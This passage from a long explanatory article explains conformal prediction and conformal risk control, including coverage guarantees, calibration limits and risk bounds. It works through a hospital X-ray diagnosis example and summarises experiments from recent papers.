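More calibration data would not ensure 95% coverage for young patients. The threshold would converge to the value that gives 95% coverage averaged over all patients, and coverage for young patients at that threshold could still be lower.

### Why no method can cover every individual

The natural remedy is to require 95% coverage for each patient, given everything the doctor can see about that patient, but Vovk proved that no useful method can achieve this for every possible distribution.

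Suppose a method has 95% coverage for one patient's exact X-ray under every distribution. This includes an altered population that differs from the real one only in that everyone whose X-ray is almost indistinguishable from this patient's has COVID-19. If "almost indistinguishable" is narrow enough, the calibration data will hardly ever include such a person. Calibration sets from the two populations then look the same, and the method produces the same prediction sets. In the altered population, this patient's set must contain COVID-19 at least 95% of the time, so it must do so in the real population too. By the same argument, it must also contain each of pneumonia, lung opacity and normal lungs at least 95% of the time.

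Each of the four diagnoses therefore appears in the set at least 95% of the time, so the average set contains at least 3.8 of them. For a numerical outcome, such as days in hospital, the interval is infinitely long at least 95% of the time. A method described by Barber and colleagues achieves this limit without using any patient data. It outputs the set of all possible outcomes with probability 95% and an empty set otherwise, which gives every patient exactly 95% coverage but no information about their outcome.

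The proof works because no calibration case has exactly the same features as the new one. If a hospital recorded only sex and age bracket, many old cases would match each new patient exactly, and it could calibrate on those alone. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and median outcome of patients with given features, so turning to averages doesn't help with richer data.

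In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman criticizes a *Nature Medicine* commentary for overlooking this limit and presenting conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty".

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use sets with 99.5% marginal coverage. These sets miss 0.5% of the time overall, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of patients, the miss rate there is 5%. They proved that when the features vary continuously, no method can do essentially better than this, as measured by average interval length.

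Higher coverage requires wider intervals, and how much wider depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with the same spread for everybody, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side and a 99.5% interval extends 2.81, so the second is 43% wider. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group at least as large as the 3% of patients in quarantine would take 99.85% marginal coverage and at least 666 calibration cases.

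### Coverage for chosen groups

The impossibility result for groups concerns coverage for every conceivable group, including arbitrary collections of unrelated X-rays. A hospital usually cares about a few groups that it can name in advance, and it can get much stronger coverage guarantees for these. Hullman warns against dismissing all conformal methods just because the simplest one guarantees only marginal coverage.

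If the groups don't overlap, the hospital can calibrate each one separately. Vovk showed that this also works for groups defined by the true outcome, which the doctor doesn't know. The hospital computes a threshold for each diagnosis, using only calibration patients who had that diagnosis. A new patient's set then includes every diagnosis whose score is at or below its own threshold. These sets contain COVID-19 for at least 95% of the patients who have it. The allowed miss rate can also differ between outcomes. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where blocking a legitimate email does more damage than letting spam through. A hospital could similarly allow a 10% miss rate for normal lungs but only 1% for COVID-19, though it would then need at least 99 calibration patients with COVID-19 before it could exclude that diagnosis.

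Calibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap, since a woman under 25 belongs to both "women" and "under 25". Barber and colleagues gave each patient the largest threshold among their groups, which is safe but often produces much larger sets than necessary. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a more precise method.

1. Let each patient's threshold be the sum of one adjustment for each group that the patient belongs to. Everybody belongs to the group "all patients".
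2. Try each possible diagnosis for the new patient in turn, and add the patient with that diagnosis to the n calibration cases.
3. Choose the adjustments that minimize the total penalty over the n+1 cases. A score above its threshold has a penalty of 1−α per unit of distance, and a score below it has a penalty of α per unit.
4. Keep the diagnosis if the new patient's score is at or below the patient's threshold.

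With α = 0.05, the loss per unit is 19 times as large for a score above the threshold as for one below it. Slightly raising the adjustment for "under 25" lowers the loss by 0.95 per unit of increase for each young patient whose score is above the threshold and raises it by 0.05 for each one whose score is below. These amounts balance at the minimum, where about 5% of the young patients have scores above the threshold. The same holds for every other group. When step 2 reaches the true diagnosis, the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so coverage is at least 95% within each group. If "all patients" is the only group, the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

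If cases are independent and no scores are tied, a group's coverage exceeds the target by at most g/((n+1)p), where g is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration cases and p is the group's share of the population. With five groups, 999 calibration cases, a 10% share and a 95% target, the excess is at most 5 percentage points. This gives an upper limit of 100%, which coverage cannot exceed anyway. With 9,999 calibration cases, the excess is at most half a point, so the limit is 95.5%.

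The method also works with gradual weights instead of group membership, such as a weight that rises with age. It then guarantees coverage in any population obtained by reweighting the original with one of the chosen weightings. For a very rich family of weightings, exact coverage is again impossible, but Gibbs and colleagues can estimate how far coverage under each weighting is from the target.

One test used public data on crime in American communities, with 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. The task was to predict the rate of violent crime with 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% overall but not after weighting communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. The new method reached 90% under all four weightings. Its estimates also showed that coverage was too low in communities with many older residents,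 for which the researchers had not requested a guarantee, and too high in communities with high median incomes.

Stronger coverage tends to require larger sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that in its experiments, its sets were much larger than the best possible ones, and attributes this partly to the stronger guarantee. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends coverage to overlapping groups that depend on both the features and the true outcome.

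### Coverage for each action

None of these groups matches the one in the quarantine example, where the misses fell on patients who received a particular treatment. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) defines action-conditional coverage to address this. For every action, the set must contain the true condition at least 1−α of the time among the patients for whom the max-min rule selects that action.

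The hospital can't list these groups in advance, because the sets determine who gets which action. Suppose 100 patients get antibiotics because their sets contain only pneumonia, and 15 of these sets are wrong. To fix this, the hospital relaxes the threshold so that the sets include more diagnoses. For 60 of the patients, the set now contains a second diagnosis, so the doctor orders tests instead. The other 40 still get antibiotics. If 7 of their sets are wrong, coverage among patients on antibiotics has dropped from 85% to 82.5%, because relaxing the threshold also changed who gets antibiotics.

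A related idea is selection-conditional coverage, which is coverage among new cases that an analyst has selected, such as those with small sets. Small sets need checking because their coverage can be lower than overall coverage. If 60% of patients have a set with one diagnosis and these sets are right 92% of the time, while all larger sets are right, overall coverage is 95.2%. In the X-ray task, a max-min doctor treats patients or sends them home without tests only when their sets contain a single diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues want a guarantee for every action at once, and they point out that selection-conditional methods typically give one only for the selected cases.

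Coverage for each action also tightens the bound on expected loss, because the action's own largest loss can replace B. Under the tenfold matrix, antibiotics have no loss if the patient has pneumonia and a loss of at most 70 otherwise. If the sets that lead to antibiotics are right 95% of the time, the average loss among patients on antibiotics is at most 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. Wang and Dobriban's rule gives the same figure but assumes 95% coverage for each individual patient. Action-conditional coverage is enough for 3.5 to be a valid bound on the average loss among all patients who get the drug.

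Zhu and colleagues built such sets by modifying Risk-Averse Calibration, which gives coverage a single weight for all patients. Their version uses a separate weight for each action. The algorithm groups the calibration cases by the action they would get under the current weights. It raises an action's weight if coverage in its group is below 1−α and lowers it if coverage is above. Some cases then get a different action, so the algorithm regroups them and repeats the adjustment.

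This approach can be more cautious than necessary. Suppose a specialized treatment works very well for a few easy cases and badly for all others. A doctor who could choose the group freely would give the treatment only to the easy cases. The algorithm has to certify whichever group the sets and the max-min rule produce, and borderline cases in that group may force it to enlarge the sets or fall back on a safe default. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best action-conditional sets always give a valid policy, but they don't prove that this policy is the best one, whereas Kiyani and colleagues had proved both for marginal coverage.

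In the X-ray task at α = 0.05, the methods chose their actions as follows.

| Method | Average set size | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate price per action | 3.373 | 4.87% | 1.11% | 2.72% | 91.31% |
| Risk-Averse Calibration | 3.252 | 30.94% | 0.68% | 0% | 68.38% |
| Ordinary conformal sets | 2.468 | 4.72% | 0.14% | 0% | 95.13% |
| Calibrated forecasts | – | 44.45% | 1.82% | 0% | 53.73% |

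The new method quarantined 115 of the 4,234 test patients, while the other methods quarantined none. The new method made critical errors (actions with very low utility) in 0.35% of cases, compared with 3.99% for Risk-Averse Calibration. Zhu and colleagues argue that the improvement did not come from excessive caution, because the average prediction set grew by less than 4%.

The sets contain an average of 3.373 of the four possible diagnoses, so they exclude very little. The method that ignores the patient averages 3.8. Any set with two or more diagnoses leads to testing, so the 8.69% of patients who got another action must have had sets with at most one diagnosis. The remaining sets must contain about 3.6 diagnoses on average, so for at least 55% of all patients, the set contained all four diagnoses and the X-ray ruled out nothing.

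This calculation assumes that the set sizes and the action frequencies describe the same sets, which can't be true for Risk-Averse Calibration. If 31.62% of patients had at most one diagnosis in their sets and all the others had four, the average set size would be at most 3.05, but the reported average is 3.252.

Size is also a poor measure of how useful a set is to this doctor. The ordinary conformal sets were much smaller, averaging 2.468 diagnoses, but led to even more testing. A set that excludes only normal lungs still has three diagnoses, yet it raises the certificate for testing from 4 to 7. The sets help by raising certificates or by justifying an action other than testing, and the second benefit was small here. If all 115 quarantined patients had COVID-19, each gained 2 units of utility compared with testing, or about 0.05 per patient over the whole test set. The low rate of critical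 errors is also less impressive when 91% of patients get tests.

The clearest benefit was in coverage. In a separate check on one uncommon action, Risk-Averse Calibration had 95.3% coverage overall but only 87.1% among the patients who got that action. The new method raised the latter figure to 92.7%, still short of the guaranteed 95%. This shortfall is more likely due to chance than to the limits of the proof. The action applied to about 5% of patients, or some 110 calibration cases, and a gap of two percentage points is not unusual with so few cases. The proof covers the action that the algorithm selects when it tries the patient's true diagnosis, whereas the doctor acts on the final set, which combines the results for all four diagnoses. These two actions should rarely differ, because with about 2,100 calibration cases, one more case barely changes the values the algorithm computes from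 them.

### The luck of the calibration draw

Even when cases aren't divided into groups, a hospital's coverage varies with its calibration data, as in the earlier example with 19 X-rays. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, since 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, which is rounded up. For independent cases without ties, the appendix of *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* gives the exact distribution of coverage as Beta(91, 10).

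The hospital's coverage is the fraction of all future patients whose true condition scores at or below the threshold. Replacing each calibration score with the fraction of future patients who score lower turns the 100 scores into random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the 91st smallest of these numbers, so it has a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

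| Coverage over all future patients | Probability, n = 100 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Below 90% | 45% |
| Below 85% | 5.5% |

Almost half of the hospitals that follow this procedure therefore miss more than 10% of their patients' conditions, and about one in 18 misses more than 15%. With B = 100, the misses at a hospital in this last group can add 15 to its average loss, rather than the 10 given by αB. The hospital can't tell from its calibration data that its miss rate is this high.

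Unlike the differences between groups, this variation shrinks with more data, in proportion to 1/√n, as Hullman and colleagues note. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration cases sufficient for most purposes. But a group that makes up 3% of those cases has only 30. If the hospital calibrates that group separately at α = 0.1, coverage in the group has a 4% chance of being below 80%.

A hospital can protect itself by using a higher threshold, and Vovk gives the formula for choosing one. To be at least 95% sure that coverage is 90% or more, a hospital with 100 cases has to use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. This raises average coverage to 95% and makes the sets larger. With 30 cases, it has to use the largest score. With 28 or fewer, even the largest score is too low, so every set must contain all four diagnoses.

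## Bounding expected loss directly: conformal risk control

To bound its expected loss, a hospital that controls only its miss rate has to assume that every miss causes the largest possible loss. It can get a more useful bound by calibrating on the losses themselves. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for any bounded loss that never increases as decisions become more cautious.

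### The rule

The method requires a conservatism parameter λ, which controls how cautious the decisions are. Suppose the doctor sends a patient home only if the model gives normal lungs a probability above λ, and orders tests for everybody else. The hospital wants to limit the harm from sending sick people home. Under the tenfold loss matrix, this harm is 90 or 100, depending on the illness, so the maximum loss is B = 100. For now, the loss is zero for healthy patients and for patients who get tests.

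Each calibration patient then has a loss curve, which gives the loss at every λ and never rises as λ increases. If a patient has pneumonia but the model reports a 70% probability of normal lungs, the loss is 100 for any λ below 0.7 and 0 from there on.

The hospital chooses α, which now stands for the tolerated expected loss, and uses the smallest λ at which

n/(n+1) × average calibration loss + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

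The n calibration losses plus one extra loss of B must total at most (n+1)α. The extra loss stands for the new patient, whose true condition the doctor doesn't know. With 99 calibration patients and α = 2, the total can be at most 200, and the new patient accounts for 100 of that. The doctor can therefore lower λ as long as at most one sick calibration patient would have gone home. If no λ meets this requirement, the hospital uses the largest λ, at which everybody gets tests.

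For losses between 0 and 1, 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0909. This limit is below 0.1 to allow for the new case, whose loss is unknown.

The loss can also come from sources other than a table of diagnoses. For example, *Conformal Risk Control* uses the fraction of a tumour that a program fails to mark, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) mentions safety violations, factual errors, delays and excess cost. A hospital that wants to limit several losses at once can compute λ for each and use the largest, because a larger, more cautious λ never raises any of the losses.

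### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the hospital's λ with the one that a better-informed hospital would choose.

1. Suppose the hospital also knew the new patient's loss curve. It could then choose the smallest λ at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α. Call this the informed λ.
2. The informed λ depends on the n+1 curves but not on their order. Because the patients are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n+1. The new patient's expected loss at the informed λ is therefore the average of the n+1 losses, which is at most α.
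3. The real hospital puts B in place of the unknown loss. B is at least as large as that loss, so any λ that meets the real hospital's condition also meets the informed hospital's. The real λ is therefore at least as large as the informed one.
4. Losses never rise with λ, so the expected loss at the real λ is also at most α.

Like coverage, this bound is marginal, so the expected loss in a small group can be much higher. Step 2 also needs exchangeability, although an importance-weighted version can correct for some changes in the population.

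With many calibration cases, the rule is only slightly more conservative than necessary. If the cases are independent, losses are never negative and the loss curves have zero probability of jumping at any point fixed in advance, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1). For B = 1 and α = 0.1, the expected loss is between 0.08 and 0.1 with 99 cases, and between 0.098 and 0.1 with 999.

Ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 if the prediction set misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and λ is the threshold for the nonconformity score. The number of calibration misses plus one can then be at most (n+1)α. With 19 X-rays and α = 0.1, this limit is 2, so one miss is allowed and the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as before.

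Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks in 2022. The first was to mark polyps, growths in the gut that can turn cancerous, on 1,781 images from several public collections. The network PraNet gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the program marked every pixel whose probability was at least 1 − λ. The loss was the fraction of the polyp's pixels left unmarked. The researchers repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

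| Task | Calibration cases | Target | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking polyps | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Listing the objects in a photograph | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Placing an image in a hierarchy of classes | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering factual questions | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

All four means are just below their targets, as the theory predicts, but the standard deviation for polyps is much larger than the gap between its mean and the target. If the results follow a bell curve, the polyp loss was above 0.1 in about 45% of the splits. Part of that variation comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images.

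A program can also miss fewer polyp pixels by marking more healthy tissue, and the rule puts no limit on that. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Risk Training* that the model gets no feedback from calibration done after training, so they fine-tune it with the calibration step inside the training loop. In their tumour experiments, models trained this way marked less healthy tissue while keeping to the same limit on missed pixels.

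### How low a limit the data can support

If losses are never negative, the rule can accept a setting only when B/(n+1) is at most α. With B = 100 and 99 calibration patients, the lowest possible α is 1. At α = 1, the hospital can use only a setting that would have sent home no sick calibration patients. To use α = 0.5, it needs at least 199 calibration patients.

A better formula can't remove this limit. Suppose exactly one of 100 patients would suffer a loss of 100 if sent home, and the patients are put in random order. The first 99 are the calibration data and the last is the new patient. The dangerous case comes last with probability 1/100, and then all 99 calibration records are clean. Any method that sends the new patient home after 99 clean records therefore has an expected loss of at least 100/100 = 1. If the patients are instead independent draws from a population in which one in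 a hundred is dangerous, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 0.37, which is still proportional to B/n.

Calibrating on losses helps when many mistakes are mild, because the rule counts each one at its actual loss. But ruling out a rare catastrophe takes as many calibration cases as it does with the coverage-based bound.

With fewer data, the agent has to rely on an action it knows to be safe for other reasons. The proof assumes that the loss at the largest λ is at most α in every case, which the calibration data don't establish. In the X-ray example, the assumption holds because a patient who gets tests doesn't go home untreated. An agent without such a fallback has no guarantee when no setting passes.

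A program can often fall back on abstaining. In Bayat and Jungers (2026), *NL2RCtrl*, a language model translates a plain-language requirement into a formal specification, from which other software builds a controller for a vehicle. The program gets several translations from the model, groups the equivalent ones and ranks the groups by size. The dial is the number of top-ranked translations that the controller must satisfy together. The loss is 1 if the program issues a controller whose specification doesn't guarantee what the user intended, and 0 if it issues no controller. If the calibration data don't support any setting of the dial, the program always abstains.

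The guarantee bounds the probability that the program issues a controller and the controller violates the requirement. The probability that an issued controller violates its requirement can be much higher. If α = 0.05 and the program issues a controller for only one requirement in five, up to a quarter of the issued controllers could violate their requirements.

The limit also becomes less severe if caution reduces the worst possible loss, so Yeh and colleagues let B vary with λ. Suppose a delivery robot can cause a loss of up to 100 at full speed but at most 5 at walking speed. With 99 clean records, the rule can certify walking speed if α is at least 0.05, but full speed only if α is at least 1.

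### Using up the unused allowance

Even a bound that varies with λ often reserves more loss than necessary for the new case. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, showed how to use the excess. They start by generalizing the argument with the 100 patients. For any group of n+1 cases, we can hold out each one in turn, calibrate on the others, and add up the losses on the held-out cases. A calibration method that ignores the order of the cases keeps the expected loss within α for every exchangeable distribution if and only if this total is at most (n+1)α for every possible group.

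Their smallest example has severe cases, with a loss of 1 − λ, and mild cases, with half that loss. There are two calibration cases and α = 0.5, so the losses on those two cases and the test case may total at most 1.5. The standard rule bounds the test loss by 1, which gives λ = 0.5 if both calibration cases are mild. Using 1 − λ as the bound instead, the largest loss possible at each λ, lowers this to 0.25.

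Suppose the new case is severe. Holding it out gives a loss of 0.75. Holding out either mild case leaves one severe and one mild case for calibration, which gives λ = 0.4 and a loss of 0.3 each time. The total is 1.35, which leaves 0.15 of the allowance unused. Dividing this equally lets each loss rise by 0.05, so the loss in the severe case may be 0.8, which allows λ = 0.2. The possibility that the new case is mild imposes no further limit. Repeating the procedure brings λ down towards 0.125.

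The improved λ is never larger than the standard one, whatever the calibration data, and it keeps the same guarantee. Bai and Ramdas tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, each with one of 100 labels. Depending on its confidence, the program gave one label, a group of five related labels or all 100. With 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, the standard rule had an average loss of 14.21% and gave an average of 10.77 labels per image. After 500 rounds of improvement, the average loss was 14.95%, with 8.92 labels per image.

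Those 500 rounds took about 138 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.003 for the standard rule, but the first 50 rounds produced at least 95% of the gain. The improvement matters most when calibration data are scarce, because with 1,000 cases and B = 1 the standard rule is usually already within 0.002 of the target.

### When more caution can raise the loss

The X-ray example left out the loss from testing healthy patients, which is 6 under the tenfold matrix. Raising λ causes more healthy patients to incur this loss, so a healthy patient's loss curve jumps from 0 to 6, and step 4 of the proof fails.

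Angelopoulos and colleagues give a counterexample showing how badly the rule can then fail. Suppose there are 100 risky settings, each of which independently has a 30% chance of causing a loss of 1 in any given case. Only the most cautious setting is harmless. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, a setting passes if at most one case has a loss. Each risky setting has about a 1% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is about 65%. When one does, the rule selects a setting with an expected loss of 0.3, so the overall expected loss is 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.19. With 1,000 risky settings, at least one almost always passes, and the overall expected loss is about 0.3. More settings and more frequent losses can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

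A simple repair replaces each patient's loss at λ with the highest loss the patient would have at λ or any more cautious setting. The new curves never rise, so the guarantee holds again. But every healthy patient now has a loss of 6 at every setting, because the more cautious settings include testing everyone. If 60% of patients are healthy, the adjusted losses average at least 3.6 at every λ, even if the actual average is much lower at some settings. The repair is useful only when the original curves rarely rise.

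More data also help. With 99 calibration cases instead of 19, the chance that any of the 1,000 risky settings passes is below one in a thousand. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind. For independent cases and m candidate settings, the unmodified rule's expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount of order B√(log m / n), provided the expected loss at the most cautious setting is at most α. For B = 1, the paper's formula gives the following limits.

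| Calibration cases | Excess, 100 settings | Excess, 200 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0563 | 0.0606 |
| 10,000 | 0.0178 | 0.0192 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0061 |

A finer grid weakens the guarantee only slightly, but small targets still require a lot of data. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.1 with 1,000 cases and 100 settings, the hospital has to aim for about 0.044. The allowance for the unknown case is only 0.001. Aldirawi and colleagues also constructed distributions for which the excess is of this order, so a better analysis of the same rule cannot remove it in general.

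### Testing each setting separately

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a method that works for losses of any shape. For each setting on a grid, the hospital uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the true expected loss is above α. It may then use any setting for which it rejects this hypothesis. If there are none, the method gives no answer.

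The hospital also chooses an error probability δ, such as 10%. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration data, every setting it keeps has an expected loss of at most α. Testing many settings raises the risk that one passes by luck. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings. Another method tests the settings in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first failure. It doesn't need to divide δ, because a dangerous setting can get through only if the first dangerous one in the sequence passes its test.

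For 99 calibration cases, each with a loss of 0 or 1, and α = δ = 0.1, the methods allow the following numbers of cases with a loss of 1.

| Method | Losses allowed among 99 cases |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 |
| Learn Then Test, fixed order | 4 |
| Learn Then Test, Bonferroni with 100 settings | 1 |

Learn Then Test is stricter because it limits the share of hospitals whose expected loss exceeds α, while conformal risk control bounds only the average over many hospitals. Under conformal risk control, some hospitals will have an expected loss above α, and if losses are never negative, the bound implies only that at most half have an expected loss of 2α or more. Learn Then Test keeps at least 90% of hospitals within α, but the other 10% could have an expected loss as high as B, so the average over all hospitals could reach 0.9α + 0.1B, which is 0.19 in this example.

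A manufacturer that calibrates thousands of devices separately can reasonably focus on the average loss across them. A hospital that calibrates once and relies on the result for years has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee. A very large B is a reason to want both guarantees.

### Repairs that rest on stability

Two papers from 2026 keep the guarantee in expectation but replace the requirement that losses never rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that the expected loss is controlled if leaving out a single case hardly changes the result of calibration. The second shows that calibration has this stability when the loss curves never rise. Any other condition that ensures stability can therefore replace the requirement on the curves.

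Stability is defined by comparing two average losses over the same n+1 cases. The first comes from leaving out each case in turn, calibrating on the others and recording the loss on the case left out. By exchangeability, its expected value equals the expected loss on a new case. The second is the average loss of a reference method that calibrates on all n+1 cases together. If the first average exceeds the second by at most s and the reference method's expected loss is at most α − s, the original method's expected loss is at most α. For curves that never rise, s is zero.

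The difference is also small when losses change smoothly with λ and the average loss curve falls steeply through α at a single value of λ. Leaving out a case then shifts λ only slightly. If a single patient's loss changes by at most 2 per unit of λ, the average curve falls by 0.5 per unit of λ where it crosses α, and there are 999 calibration cases, then s is at most 2/(0.5 × 1,000) = 0.004. But if the average curve comes close to α at two distant values of λ, leaving out one case can move λ from one to the other, and s can be large.

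The hospital has to estimate s. Angelopoulos uses the bootstrap, which draws many data sets from the calibration data with replacement and computes the difference in each. No one has yet proved that this estimate is large enough, so the adjusted method has a strict guarantee only when s is known.

In one experiment, an image classifier could decline to answer when its confidence was low, and the aim was 90% accuracy on the images it answered. With 1,000 calibration images, the estimated s was 0.006. The unadjusted rule had an accuracy slightly below 90% and the adjusted one slightly above. Learn Then Test was much more conservative, and the classifier answered fewer images under it. In another experiment, which limited the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp, s was about 0.00007 and the adjustment made almost no difference. These losses were well behaved, but the counterexample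 with independent settings shows that other losses may not be.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) changed the search as a step towards controlling an agent's whole policy. Its generalized conformal risk control starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards bolder ones, and stops before the first setting that fails the usual condition. A bold setting can therefore pass only if every more cautious one does. In the counterexample, the search meets a risky setting immediately after the safe one. That setting will probably fail, which stops the search before it reaches the later settings that would pass by luck.

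Changing the direction alone does not give a guarantee. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K is the most that a loss can change per unit of λ, and ε is how far the chosen λ moves on average when one calibration case replaces another. If K = 2 and λ moves by 0.005, the excess is at most 0.01. If K is known, the agent can aim for a lower target and keep the expected loss within α. The generalized search is always at least as cautious as Angelopoulos's version for a single dial, and its stability condition is usually easier to meet, but neither result is a special case of the other.

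They tested the method on answers to medical questions by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model from 2023. Another model had split the answers into claims, each labelled true or false by comparison with a reference answer. The program removed claims with a confidence score below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. If an answer has three claims and one is false, removing a true claim increases the share from a third to a half.

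Over 25 random splits, the generalized method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target. It also kept at least as many of the true claims as Learn Then Test or the repair that adjusts each loss curve, and often many more. That repair uses the worst setting for each answer separately. The generalized method uses only the average curve, whose peaks are lower because the worst setting differs between answers. The model that generated the answers is old, but the comparison between calibration methods doesn't depend on how good the answers were.

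### Limiting the worst cases

A bound on expected loss does not distinguish many small errors from a few large ones with the same average. In the polyp task, an average loss of 0.1 could mean that the program misses a tenth of every polyp, or that it misses one polyp in ten completely. The second is much worse, because a doctor who sees most of a polyp marked will probably find the rest.

One remedy is to limit how often the loss exceeds a chosen level. The hospital records 1 when more than half of a polyp is unmarked and 0 otherwise, then applies the standard rule to these numbers. This controls the value at risk but again ignores the size of losses above that level.

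Conditional value at risk, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, takes their size into account. *Conformal Risk Control* left open whether a similar method could bound it, and Yeh and colleagues showed in 2025 that it could. They use a standard formula for conditional value at risk, the smallest value over all numbers t of

t + average of (loss − t)₊ / 0.05,

where the subscript plus again means that negative differences count as zero. For any fixed t, the expression is therefore at least as large as the conditional value at risk. It is also the average of an adjusted loss, t + (loss − t)₊/0.05, which is bounded and never rises with λ if the original loss doesn't. The hospital can apply the standard rule to the adjusted loss, as long as it chooses t without looking at the calibration data.

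The choice of t affects how tight the bound is. If every case has a loss of 6, the worst 5% also average 6. The formula gives 6 with t = 6, but 6/0.05 = 120 with t = 0. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing t on a separate set of cases.

A natural choice for the harm from sending sick patients home is t = 0, because this harm is zero for most patients. The adjusted loss is then 20 times the original, and its bound rises from 100 to 2,000. Limiting the average of the worst 5% to 40 gives the same λ as limiting the overall average to 2. To limit the average of the worst 5% to 2, the hospital needs at least 999 calibration patients, compared with 49 for the overall average. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the general reason: the average of the worst cases depends on the events that people observe least often.

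Other measures give some weight to every case but more to the bad ones. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses weighted averages of the loss quantiles, because most text from a language model is harmless and an ordinary average can hide the rare harmful output. The overall average, value at risk and conditional value at risk are special cases with different weights. If the weights never fall as the losses get worse, the result is a spectral risk measure.

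Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, calibrate such measures for vehicles that avoid obstacles. They multiply each calibration loss by a weight that depends on its rank in the true distribution of losses, and use the result to set a safety margin around each predicted obstacle position. In simulations, vehicles using their method were safer than vehicles whose planner relied on an inaccurate model of the uncertainty. However, Eom and Ersal have to estimate the distribution of losses from a separate data set, while their proof applies to the true distribution. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of this estimate, which is least reliable for the rare, large losses that get the most weight.

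## What happens when people choose from a prediction set

The theorems about the max-min rule and related rules assume that the agent follows the rule. A doctor who looks at a prediction set and then uses their own judgement may not follow it. The set still contains the true diagnosis at the guaranteed rate, but this no longer limits how often the doctor's decision turns out badly. Only experiments can show how well people decide with prediction sets.

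Babbar, Bhatt and Weller reported in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) that people did better with prediction sets than with a model's single best guess. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues objected in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) that the earlier team had picked the test images by hand, so the images were not exchangeable with the calibration data. Their own trial was larger, and they published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

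### Conformal sets against lists of three

The main trial had 450 paid participants and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, labeling the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Participants knew the coverage and could choose an answer outside the set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of help approximately, and the conformal sets differed only in being smaller on average and growing when the model was unsure.

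The table gives the gains in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among participants.

| Task | Coverage | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains are statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.5 means the average participant with conformal sets did better than about 69% of those with lists of three. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the names task.

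Most of the benefit seems to come from sets with one label. In a follow-up on the emotions task, Cresswell and colleagues raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of the same size in both versions, but the second version had fewer single-label sets. On the objects task, conformal sets helped much more when they came from a stronger model, which produced more single-label sets.

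The model alone was still more accurate than people with sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, its top answer was right 67.2% of the time. On the object task, people with sets did better than the model overall. But the model was poor at recognizing a few objects, such as bandages and batteries, and its sets tended to make people less accurate on those objects than they were without help.

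### A thousand labels and damaged images

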